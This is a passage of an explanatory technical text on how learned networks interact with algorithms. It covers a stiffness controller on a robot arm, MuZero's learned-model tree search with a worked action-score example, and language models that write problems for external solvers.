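where k is the stiffness and d the damping. If k is 50 newton-metres per radian and a load pulls on the joint with 5 newton-metres, the arm comes to rest 0.1 radians below its target. A person who steers the robot remotely aims higher to compensate, and a network that copies those commands learns the same correction. If an engineer later doubles k, the arm will settle 0.05 radians too high. The network has adapted to the algorithm beneath it through the data, although no gradient ever passed through the controller.

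### Tree search around a learned model

An algorithm can also run in full without gradients passing through it. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019, learns to play board games and video games without being given the rules. One network turns the current position or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state for any action, and a third outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future success.

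Before each move, a tree search runs many simulations inside this learned model. At every point it picks the action with the highest score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the action so far, P the network's probability for that action, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the total number of tries for all actions, and c a constant of about 1.25. Suppose action A has P = 0.7, Q = 0.4 and 12 tries, and action B has P = 0.3, Q = 0.6 and 4 tries. Their scores are 0.67 and 0.90, so the search tries B next. If the Q values stay the same, after 50 simulations it will have tried A about 20 times and B about 30 times.

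Training uses these counts as labels. The network assigned 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, and training moves these values towards 0.4 and 0.6, so that the next search starts from a better guess. The gradient passes through the learned model for a few predicted steps, but not through the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues could therefore use discrete choices in the search without relaxing them or storing them for a backward pass, and could change the number of simulations after training.

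MuZero lacks a direct correction for search errors, like the one that taught the puddle robot's model to predict two-cell moves. Its model only learns to predict rewards, values and search results, and its value estimates have to make up for a search that is too shallow. The search also requires many network evaluations per move, and a drone that needs a command every 20 milliseconds may not have time for them.

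MuZero fits Sutton's argument well because it combines search with learning. People designed every step of that search, but a built-in search is not always necessary. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that the recurrent agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban, while Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the agents rival it.

### Solvers that a language model calls

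A language model can use existing software for the part of a task that needs exact computation. To plan deliveries, for example, it can write out the variables, costs and constraints in a solver's input language, run the solver and read the result. This is far more flexible than a solver layer, whose designer has to fix the form of the problem before training. The model can use a shortest-path solver for one question and a quadratic programming solver for the next.

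The weak point is the step before the solver. Suppose the shop from the earlier example has room for two units and a true demand of one, but the language model misreads the sales report and enters a forecast of three. The solver correctly returns two, the best order for that forecast, and reports no error because the problem was well formed.

Developers can train the model on such failures by trial and error, rewarding it when the final answer is right. This is a form of the score-function method, and each attempt gives little information. On a 30×30 Warcraft map, a solver layer returns a separate correction for each of the 900 tile costs, whereas a reward is a single number for the whole answer. The layer has the advantage when a network has to estimate many quantities from images and the task always has the same form, while the tool is better suited to problems that are easy to state in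 text and change form from one request to the next.

A layer also runs every time the network does, while a language model may answer without calling the tool. Developers can require the call, but then they have to know in advance which requests need it.
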